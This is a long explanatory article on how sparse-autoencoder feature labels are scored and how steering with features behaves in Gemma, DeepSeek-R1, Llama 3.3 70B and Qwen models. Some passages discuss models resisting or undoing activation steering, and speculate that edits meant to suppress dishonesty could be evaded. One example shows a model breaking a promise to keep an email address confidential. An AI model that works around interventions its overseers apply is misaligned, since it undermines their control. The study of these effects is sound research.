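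A label's score can depend heavily on the range of activations in the test passages. Suppose the test for the invented feature has 100 passages that activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. Using the label "Gen-Z slang", the scoring model correctly identifies all ten of the strongest passages, six of the next ten and two from each of the other eight groups, for a total of 32. It also correctly rejects 98 of the passages that don't activate the feature, so its accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%. On a test with only the strongest tenth and an equal number of non-activating passages, the same wrong label would score about 99%.

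Scores from different projects are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in label scores to pipeline choices. Projects also use the same name for different tests. The simulation prompt in that paper requires one number per passage, whereas OpenAI's simulation method requires one per token.

### What activates a feature and what it causes

A label can pass all of these tests and still be a poor guide to steering, because the tests only check the text that the model reads. OpenAI listed this among the limits of its method in 2023. Its example was a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences.

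The invented feature has the same problem even with the right label. It might cause the model to write a definition, or it might only represent which word is being discussed, in which case turning it up could have no visible effect until the text becomes incoherent.

A fifth test from Paulo and colleagues, intervention scoring, looks at effects. They steer the model, show the output to a scoring model and measure how much more likely the label becomes than it was after unsteered output:

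S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | unsteered text)]

Edits are compared only at equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's predictions. Otherwise the strongest edit would tend to score highest, since a model that repeats one word forever is very easy to describe. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with high fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores on average. The two scores used separately written labels, so this means that the features easiest to describe by what activates them are, if anything, a little harder to describe by what they do. It doesn't mean that a good input label makes steering worse. One feature made the model write words about reputation, but there was no simple description of what activated it.

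In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure the distinction with two scores that need no written label. For each feature, they multiply its direction d_j by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. This shortcut, the logit lens, skips the layers between the feature and the output. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form a list ℓ, which stands in for the feature's meaning.

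The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens, T, that are on the list:

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up hard. They take the listed token that now ranks highest among possible next tokens, and combine its rank r with its probability p, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary:

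P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

If steering a slang feature makes "bruh" the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.4, the output score is about 0.4. If "bruh" only reaches a probability of 0.00001, the score is at most 0.00001. Without steering, the listed tokens are unlikely after a neutral prompt, so a single steered pass is enough to estimate the score.

Two of their examples show how far apart the input and output scores can be. A feature in layer 8 that activates on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 whose list consisted of forms of the word "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it turned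 "She saw" into a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores, while those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Few features had both. Those that did sometimes steered the model towards a neighbouring word. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write about lenses.

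The middle layers were low on both scores, even though most people steer there. However, the output score is high only for features that immediately promote a few particular tokens. Concision, unlike slang, has no such tokens, and a middle-layer feature may act through its effect on later layers. A low output score in the middle of a model is therefore weak evidence that a feature can't steer.

Choosing features by output score helped. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. Dropping features that scored below 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4, while dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Some of this gain comes from how it was measured, because the output score and the success measure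 are based on the same 20 tokens.

Steering with many features at once doesn't remove the need to choose the right ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several methods of ranking features, steering with more and more of the top-ranked features from each. With every method, steering eventually stopped improving as features were added, because those with little effect or the opposite effect began to outweigh the useful ones.

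### AxBench: labelled features against prompting

The largest of these comparisons, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), started with 500 labels for each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features. The team tried to make the model write about each labelled concept, using the SAE feature and a range of other methods.

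For each concept, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions. They ran the steering methods at 14 strengths, using five of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0. A feature with the wrong label therefore scores 0 even if it steers the model smoothly towards something else.

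The steering scores below are averages over each model's two layers. The last column shows how well each method detects the concept in text across all four layers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
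| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting clearly did best, and its lead grew on the larger model. Among the simpler methods, the difference between two averages beat the SAE features, but the probe did not. For every steering method, a stronger edit made the model worse at following the instruction.

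The detection column is more useful for judging labels. A feature that tracked its labelled concept should separate text with the concept from text without it, but the SAE features scored only 0.70. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection rose to 0.92 but steering did not improve. The probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. On this evidence, describing more accurately what activates a feature won't necessarily lead to a better steering feature.

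Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE result partly to the labels, which tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract patterns. Most of the competing methods also had the advantage of training on up to 144 examples written for each concept, which the SAEs did not have.

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of the test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. These features scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench, which Arad and colleagues describe as a two- to threefold improvement. But their own run without selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Compared with that run, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They also say that SAEs reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20, which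 is consistent with a comparison to LoRA's 0.602. However, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at that layer, and prompting scored 1.075.

The averages are also not directly comparable, because the filtered SAE score covers only the concepts whose features passed the threshold, while the other methods were scored on all 500. If the slang feature failed the filter, for example, the higher average doesn't help someone who wants to steer a model toward slang.

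### The 2026 reply

In May 2026, a reply from the Technical University of Denmark, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, so no language model wrote any of the labels. For each feature, Jørgensen and Hansen measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They then looked for the features whose predictions best matched each tag.

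Their measure of a match is a modified F1 score. With TP for correct detections, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, it is:

F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

In the ordinary F1 score, w is 1. Here w depends on how common the tag is, so that scores for rare and common tags can be compared, and the setting they chose penalizes false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature picks out 80 of them plus 20 other posts. Its ordinary F1 is 0.80, but its modified score is 0.42. A feature for sport in general would score much lower.

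They dropped tags with too few posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs of tag and feature. They tested each pair on Gemma 2 9B with 20 instructions and 20 steering strengths, using AxBench's ratings. On several forums, the SAE features did about as well as AxBench's LoRA result for this model, roughly 0.6 out of 2. The original Neuronpedia labels gave about the same low scores as before. Prompting remained ahead and improved with the simpler labels too. Steering and prompting were close on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap came from fluency and following instructions.

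The result held on data not used to tune the method, including a second layer and four of the forums. But Jørgensen and Hansen's reply addressed an easier question than AxBench did, because they kept the best matches between features and common one-word topics, while AxBench used whatever labels Neuronpedia had. Relabelling also accounted for only part of the gain, since the features they selected steered better than random ones even under their old labels.

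According to the reply, AxBench used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept. More surprisingly, the reply's results disagree with Arad's. Removing the output score from the reply's method made only a modest difference, so a good match with human tags was enough to find features that steer. That finding seems inconsistent with AxBench, where picking features with labelled examples didn't help. The results may differ because the reply used simpler tags and kept only the best matches.

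With an alcohol feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly, which earned a successful score of 1.5. With another feature turned up, it filled its calculation of a 14% tip on $47.50 with mentions of gold and silver medals and got the answer wrong. The judge also made mistakes. With a "spain" feature turned up, the model wrote its code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave 0 for the concept.

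Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products. They also tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs, but could not steer the model well.

### One label, several behaviours

Even a label confirmed by steering may hold only at the strength tested. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (May 2026) that the usual check covers one cell of a grid. The grid's columns are steering strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and its rows are the feature alone, several features together, and random directions.

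Their main case is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The feature activated most strongly on the model's own statements that, as an AI, it has no thoughts or emotions, so its label was "AI self-disclaimer". If the label described the feature's effect, turning the feature up should produce at least as many disclaimers. On questions such as "Are you sentient?", the unsteered model gave a disclaimer 87.5% of the time. At a strength of +500, about a third of the typical length of the residual stream vector for a prompt, the rate fell to 34.4%. At +1,000 it fell to zero, and the model wrote like a philosopher, describing itself as deep in contemplation.

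This result is less striking because the philosopher mostly wrote badly. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had no repeated phrases and a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for loops and very short answers flagged none of the answers at +500. This matters when testing a slang edit, because a model can pass that check while repeating the same few phrases.

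The same test on Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Turning down a feature with a similar label cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. It also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which the label gave no reason to expect. The text was as varied as normal. Some labels did predict the effect of steering. As the strength of a Qwen feature labelled as being about humans creating art increased, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose fairly steadily.

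Steering several features at once had effects that no single label predicted. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned down three Qwen features for philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder, then asked for a tomato soup recipe. Turning down any one feature at that strength left the recipe intact. With all three down, the model kept the layout of a recipe but filled parts of it with meaningless codes. Across six prompts, 7 of 72 answers had such codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the edit was equally large but in a random direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, turning one feature down harder did about as much damage as turning down three, so part of the effect comes from the size of the edit. The finding still matters for blocking a behaviour, which Goodfire found often takes several features.

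The paper doesn't establish how common misleading labels are. A search through the top 50 Qwen features found no other convincing case, though the model's text was already breaking down at the steering strengths that changed its style. The labels came from the model's own answers to a few dozen prompts, and a broader sample might have shown the contemplative writing from the start.

### Splitting and absorption

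Some labels are incomplete because an SAE with a larger dictionary can split one broad feature into several narrow ones. A small SAE might have a single slang feature, while a bigger one trained on the same model has separate features for gaming chat, insults and compliments. A labelling model could call all three "slang", and someone who picked the insults feature by mistake would get a coding agent that insults the user. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite Leask and colleagues, who found that no dictionary size gives a basic set of features that stays the same at other sizes.

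Absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature already represents the general concept there. It happens because SAEs are trained to use few features per token. Suppose that on the phrase "no cap" the residual stream contains 3 units of a general slang direction s and 4 units of a perpendicular direction c specific to that phrase. The SAE could reconstruct this with two features, one activated at 3 and the other at 4. It could also learn a single feature with the direction (3s + 4c)/5 and activate it at 5. Both give the same vector, but the second uses one feature instead of two.

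The general slang feature would then be at 0 on "no cap", but its label would still be "slang", and its top examples would not show the gap. Turning the feature up would work normally, because that adds s wherever the experimenter chooses. But setting it to 0 would not remove slang from "no cap", because the feature is already at 0 there and the "no cap" feature would still add its 3 units of s.

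### How large the tested models were

All of these steering tests used small models. The largest was Gemma 2 9B, and Kimi K2 has more than 100 times as many parameters. Wu and colleagues say they stopped at 9 billion because labels for the next larger model's SAE, on Gemma 2 27B, were not public. Anthropic's team scored labels on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size is unpublished, but simulation scoring only tests whether a label predicts when a feature activates, not what steering with it does.

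None of this is direct evidence about labels on models above 100 billion parameters, and the hints about the effect of size are mixed. OpenAI found in 2023 that its explanations got worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain, but the models that write the labels have improved greatly since then. Results also vary between models of similar size, as the Danish group's failure on Llama 3.1 8B shows, so a labelling method that works on Gemma would need to be tested again on Kimi.

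For a single feature that test is easy, because the experimenter can turn the feature up and read the output. Goodfire describes feature 43205 by what Kimi writes when the feature is on, so the gap between input and output matters less for the slang itself. Turning the feature up could still have effects that are not in the label.

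## DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, where stronger steering can fail or be undone

Turning a feature up normally strengthens a behaviour until the text becomes incoherent. Two open-weight models much larger than Gemma 2 9B do not always follow this pattern. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, can return to its ordinary behaviour as the edit gets stronger. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B occasionally breaks off a steered answer and starts again.

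### Two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1

Goodfire's 2025 post *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs for R1 as the first public ones for a true reasoning model, or for any model of that size. Goodfire trained one on its own general reasoning dataset, which it also released, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large set of worked mathematical reasoning. The configuration file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* gives the maths SAE an input width of 7,168, a dictionary four times that size and a k of 128, so fewer than one in 200 of its 28,672 features can be active on any token.

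Few outside researchers can run a model as large as R1, so Goodfire published databases of the texts that activate each feature most. Anyone can use these to check what a feature responds to, but seeing what it does when turned up requires running the model. Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for one of the two SAEs and replaced it on 17 April, so results from earlier downloads of that SAE may be invalid.

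Goodfire says the SAEs contain many features for behaviours central to reasoning, such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another. Goodfire's two steering examples use a feature for division and one for answering quickly.

### Steering fails during the opening phrase

Goodfire usually starts steering at the first token of a response. With R1, steering from the start of the chain of thought failed, and it only worked well after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". R1 writes such openings almost automatically, and more than 95% of its English chains of thought begin with "Okay,".

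In Goodfire's example, the prompt was "What is 1024 times 2?" and feature 22286, "Division", was turned up to make R1 divide instead of multiply, which would change the answer from 2,048 to 512. Goodfire shows strengths from 0 to 10 but lists +5, +6 and +7 first, apparently because those settings worked. It doesn't define the unit, so these numbers can't be compared with strengths in other work.

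Goodfire hypothesizes that these openings were so common in R1's training that the model in effect treats them as part of the prompt. It cites attention sinks as evidence, describing them as tokens with far higher activations than normal. Goodfire usually sees these at the start of the response in other models, but in R1 they appeared towards the end of the opening phrase. The mix of active features also differed sharply between the prompt and opening phrase together, the rest of the chain of thought, and the final answer.

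This may explain why the opening looks like a prompt inside the model, but it doesn't explain why steering fails there. An edit that starts at the first token also covers every token after the opening, and steering only those later tokens works, so editing the opening must interfere with steering. It might change the stored results that later tokens use, or make the model begin in an unusual way. The opening's resemblance to a prompt can't be the whole reason, since Templeton and colleagues also edited the prompt when they steered Claude 3 Sonnet.

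The Kimi demonstration doesn't show whether Kimi K2 Thinking has the same problem, because Bissell turned on the slang feature after the agent had started working. An experimenter who steered a reasoning model from its first token and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the feature does nothing.

### Too much steering can bring back the original behaviour

Goodfire was also surprised that steering some R1 features too strongly made the model return to its unsteered behaviour. Its text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire's example is feature 15072, "Answer Quickly", which is meant to make R1 spend less time thinking. Goodfire asked "What is the meaning of life?" at strengths from 1 to 10, again listing 5, 6 and 7 first.

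Goodfire suggests that R1 implicitly recognises its own confusion when an edit disturbs its activations too much, then stops and corrects course. Reasoning models may be especially prone to this, Goodfire thinks, because their training might make them implicitly more aware of their internal state. It cites as a sign of this awareness that they often backtrack when a line of reasoning isn't working. If the effect is general, edits meant to suppress something like dishonesty might fail because the model finds a way around them.

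The observation can be explained without any awareness of confusion. The later layers might respond to a moderate amount of the "answer quickly" direction but not to a huge amount, so the model would carry on as usual. The example is also hard to interpret because a confused model that keeps starting over will think for longer, which could look like a return to its normal, slower thinking. The chain of thought would help to separate these explanations. If the model is correcting itself, the text should start out steered and then change, whereas if the feature has stopped working, the text should be ordinary from the first word.

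Goodfire says it had not systematically investigated how often either effect occurs or what causes it. It gives no count of features or prompts, so reversal could be common in R1 or limited to a few features.

Even a rare reversal could mislead someone testing whether slang harms tool calls. If a strong edit stops producing slang, the tool calls may work because the model is writing normally again.

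### The Llama 3.3 70B SAE and Ember

Goodfire had already released a steerable version of Llama 3.3 70B through Ember, a hosted service that let users read and edit the model's features without running it themselves. *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) announced the service on 23 December 2024. In January 2025, Goodfire made the SAE itself available to download, as described in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The SAE reads layer 50 of the model's 80, and an average of 121 features are active on each token. Goodfire trained it on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations.

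Ember users could set a single feature to a chosen value, or describe a behaviour and let a function called AutoSteer pick the features and their strengths. They could also select a word in the model's answer and see which features contributed to it. In *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Bissell (2025) demonstrated this by giving a Llama model his email address and telling it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then gave him the address as soon as he asked. He selected the word "confidential" in the model's reply, found a feature for sensitive information and raised it by about 60%, and the model then refused to reveal the address. One refusal doesn't show how reliable the fix was, or whether the model would withhold the address from a tool that needed it.

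Bissell also showed a feature used as a trigger. When the model began to discuss soft drinks, a beverage feature became active and the software inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola. This method steered the model with an ordinary prompt and used the feature only to time it.

Steering Llama 3.3 70B to change its style can also make its facts less accurate. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4 a few pirate expressions appeared, and at around 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong and some quantities were given in knots, and at 1.4 every factual claim was wrong. Goodfire doesn't know how steering damages the recall of facts.

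This result comes from a single question, and the edit was not compared with a prompt asking for pirate talk, which might also have led the model to measure a galaxy in knots. But the edit changed the style at a lower strength than the one at which most of the facts went wrong, so testing a style edit at only one strength could make it look either safe or very harmful. A language model scored the answers on whether they were coherent and sounded like a pirate. Its scores did not reflect the factual errors and were still high at a strength of 1.4.

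In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), AutoSteer also cut a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 87% to 73%.

These results are consistent with Deng's admission that Goodfire's first steering API fell short of prompting and fine-tuning. On the same Latent Space episode, she said that SAE features had also disappointed as detectors. Classifiers trained on the raw activations often did better, although SAEs worked well on noisy data for the Japanese retailer Rakuten. Goodfire withdrew Ember's SAE interface in February 2026, the month of the episode, but still lists the Llama and R1 SAEs for download, so researchers can steer with them on their own servers.

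### A steered model that interrupts itself

Researchers outside Goodfire used the Llama SAE to measure how often a steered model returns to the question on its own. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while adding an unrelated feature on every generated token.

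In one run, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probability while a feature about body positions stayed on throughout. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, though with a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

McKenzie and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average first-attempt score of 30 out of 100. A language model split each answer into attempts, counting a new one only if the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt. The researchers counted an answer as endogenous steering resistance when its last attempt scored higher than its first.

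Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts helped. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2 up to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers included a restart. The effect doesn't depend on SAE directions, since steering the 70B model with directions taken from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

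The comparison can't show that larger models resist steering more, because only one large model resisted, and it differs from the others in training as well as size. The researchers also steered it earlier in the network, at layer 33, or 41% of the way through, compared with 59% for Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier edit leaves more layers in which the model can counteract it. They chose that layer partly because the self-correction was easier to interpret there, and they acknowledge that the choice could have biased the result.

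The evidence on strength is also limited. Restarts were most common slightly below the usual strength and became rarer as stronger edits made the text repetitive. But each strength had only about 226 answers, so the peak restart rate of 2.7% is about six answers, and the peak improvement rate of 1.0% is about two.

### Does the model detect the edit, or read its own mistake?

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model needs any internal sign of the steering to restart an answer. They gave the same model, with steering off, the off-topic beginnings of steered answers and let it continue as if it had written them. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on how much text it was given, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases on the same source questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

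Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to make this model correct itself, and it need not detect that its activations have been changed. Steering seems to make correction harder. R1 is a different model, but the same test could be run on it by copying the start of an oversteered chain of thought into an unsteered run.

Staying on topic after the restart may need more explanation, because the feature is still pushing the model off topic. In a second test, based on 447 successful corrections, McKenzie and colleagues compared the relevance of three kinds of steered text. Continuations with no helpful text before them scored 8.7, those that followed an on-topic passage as long as the correction scored 30.4, and the model's own corrections scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that ordinary on-topic context explains roughly half of the recovery.

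The other half may be smaller than it looks. The researchers counted a correction as successful only if it scored higher than the first attempt, so the natural corrections were selected partly for being good, while the continuations after the on-topic passages were not. A fairer comparison would restart the steered model just after each correction phrase, generate new continuations and score all of them.

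### Removing the features linked to self-correction

To find a mechanism, the researchers searched for features that responded differently when an answer matched its question than when it was paired with the wrong question. Ember's contrast tool returned 26. They then repeated the experiment with all 26 set to zero during steering.

| Condition | Answers | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|
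| Steering only | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 chosen features removed | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, 26 random features removed | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The third row combines three sets of random features, matched to the chosen ones for how often and how strongly they activate. The first attempts were about equally bad in all three conditions. With nearly 5,000 answers in each of the first two rows, the fall from 3.8% to 2.8% is unlikely to be due to chance. The chosen features contribute to self-correction, but most of it remains without them.

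It is much less clear what the 26 features represent. The feature most associated with off-topic answers is labelled "Technical term definition transitions", and another seems to concern acknowledgements in academic writing. Eight of the 26 were more active on matching answers than on mismatched ones. On 20 new questions, removing only those eight reduced successful corrections about as much as removing the other 18. One would not expect this from a set of simple error detectors. McKenzie and colleagues do not claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

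They also say that removing features cut successful corrections on the new questions by 30–45%. Their table shows a smaller fall for all 26 together, from 5.0% to 3.8%, or 24%. Each condition had about 240 answers, so successes fell from about 12 to nine, too few to confirm the main result.

### What self-correction could mean for a slang edit

The study provides little direct evidence about slang because it excluded most features of that kind. McKenzie and colleagues kept only features with concrete labels because they reasoned that models struggle to recognise an abstract edit as abnormal. They also told the model rating the labels to score conversational styles low. A coding agent that answers in slang is still on topic, so it may have nothing to correct.

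An agent steered into doing the wrong task could correct itself, especially if its instructions tell it to check its work. With an added instruction to stop and return to the question after any drift from the topic, Llama 3.3 70B's restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and its rate of successful correction rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Anyone steering an agent should therefore test it with the system prompt it will normally use.

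Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but each restart was no more likely to improve the answer.

### A formula linking strength to behaviour

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes that steering and examples in the prompt change behaviour in the same way, by shifting the odds the model assigns to a concept. On the podcast, Bissell called the result almost a formula for converting between steering and prompting.

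Suppose a model can answer yes or no to questions about its personality, and p is the probability that its answer matches a target persona. If the prompt contains N examples of that persona answering and the steering strength is α, then:

log(p / (1 − p)) = aα + b + γN^(1−s)

The left side is the log odds, which is 0 when both answers are equally likely. The constant b is the model's starting tendency, a is how much one unit of steering shifts it, and γ is how much the examples count. The exponent s, which the paper calls α, makes each extra example count for less than the one before.

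The steering term follows from assuming that the model represents the concept as a direction d and that the log odds rise linearly as the residual stream moves along d. Adding αd moves every activation the same distance along d, so it adds the same amount to the log odds for every question. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the model's prior belief in the concept, and the examples are evidence.

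With invented values of a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and s = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities when there are no examples:

| Steering strength α | Log odds | Probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% |

The curve is S-shaped. One unit of steering adds 10 percentage points at the start and 38 in the middle, so a small change in strength can make an edit appear to switch on suddenly, as the pirate style did.

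Setting the log odds to 0 gives the number of examples needed to reach 50%:

N* = [−(aα + b) / γ]^(1/(1−s))

In the invented case, N* is 16 without steering and 4 at a strength of 1, so one unit of steering replaces 12 examples.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and s for each model and persona, using steering directions built from contrasting prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour across five personas. The formula did as well on Llama 3.1 70B. These results are averages over 100 sets of examples, so the formula describes typical behaviour and may be wrong for any single prompt.

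### Why reversal doesn't fit the formula

The formula can't produce the reversal that Goodfire saw in R1. When a is positive, each increase in α raises the log odds, so the probability of the target behaviour can level off near 100% but never decline.

Bigelow and colleagues say the formula holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama 3.1 8B, that range was −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. At strengths as high as 10, the steered behaviour declined towards 50%, which is chance on a yes-or-no question. In the invented case, a return to the original behaviour would mean falling back to 2%. Too much steering lost the intended effect in both models, but Llama moved towards random answers, a sign that it had broken down, whereas R1 reportedly behaved normally again before its text became incoherent.

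Self-correction is easier to reconcile with the formula, because the text a model has already written becomes part of its context. Once Llama starts explaining probability again, those sentences are evidence against the steered topic and can outweigh the constant steering towards it. This is consistent with the finding that an on-topic passage raised the relevance of steered text from 8.7 to 30.4. But the formula doesn't predict when a model will write "Wait".

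A similar process might explain R1's reversal without R1 being aware of its internal state. A stronger edit could produce more obvious mistakes in the chain of thought, which R1 would then read and correct. The extra corrections would have to outweigh the effect of the stronger steering. In Llama 3.3 70B they apparently didn't, since restarts became rarer at high strengths. R1's training in reasoning might make it better at recovering, but Bigelow and colleagues didn't test reasoning models or SAE features.

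The formula also covers only the behaviour the edit is meant to change. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports the same S-shaped rise for the target concept, but also that the probabilities of other concepts could change in different ways as strength increased. A curve fitted to Kimi's use of slang would therefore not predict how many of its tool calls fail, so an experimenter would have to measure those failures separately at each strength.

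## Qwen models steered by published features and by single neurons

The edits described so far used directions that researchers first had to train or calculate. Turning up a single neuron requires no SAE, because each neuron in an MLP block already adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream. Alibaba's Qwen models allow a comparison between steering with SAE features and steering with single neurons, since the company has published SAEs for seven of them and researchers elsewhere have studied individual Qwen neurons.

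### SAEs for every layer of seven models

*Qwen-Scope* (Boyi Deng, Xu Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs for the residual stream, two for each of seven models. Each group has one SAE per layer, and the release contains 544 SAEs in all.

| Model | Layers | Width of stream | Dictionary size | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
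| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 80K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 48 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 (32K), 100 (128K) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (MoE) | 40 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 (32K), 100 (128K) |

The largest of these models has about a thirtieth of Kimi K2's parameters. (Yap's agent experiments on it use a different, independently trained set of SAEs.)

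Alibaba Cloud says the team sampled half a billion tokens from the models' private pretraining data, a sixth as many as Goodfire used for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another set of SAEs for Qwen3, which was trained on a public dataset and also covers the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks.

The rival set also uses the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, the ones people chat with. Except for Qwen3.5-27B, Alibaba's team used base models, which have only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning changes a model's activations, so anyone who wants to steer a Qwen agent with a base-model feature should first check that it still responds to the same things.

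During training, the team discarded activations with extremely large norms, which occurred mostly in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested six of the SAEs on Qwen3-8B-Base, notes that the team doesn't specify the exact cut-off. The omission matters more for measuring reconstruction than for steering, because the team steers by plain addition, which doesn't use the reconstruction.

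### Removing stray Chinese and adding a classical style

*Qwen-Scope* suggests finding a feature for steering by either searching automated labels or contrasting two groups of texts. The second method works like the older difference vectors, except that the experimenter runs both groups through the SAE and picks the features whose average activation differs most between them.

In the first steering example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked the SAE's features by how strongly they activated on that answer and found a Chinese-language feature, number 6159, near the top. They suppressed this feature while the model generated a new answer, which was entirely in English.

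One answer without Chinese is weak evidence that the edit worked, because unwanted Chinese is rare. In a later experiment with ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B-Base wrote it in 0.96% of responses. At that rate, a second attempt at a prompt would contain no Chinese about 99 times in 100 even without the edit. The prompt in the example may produce unwanted Chinese much more often than average, but only repeated runs with and without the edit would show that.

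The second example is closer to the slang edit in Kimi. The model had to continue a story in modern Chinese, and the team amplified feature 36398, which is associated with classical Chinese. The continuation shifted to a classical literary style, and the team reports that it still followed the direction of the prompt. This is again only one text, and the team didn't score how well the story held together or compare the edit with a prompt asking for classical Chinese.

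### What the Qwen team measured
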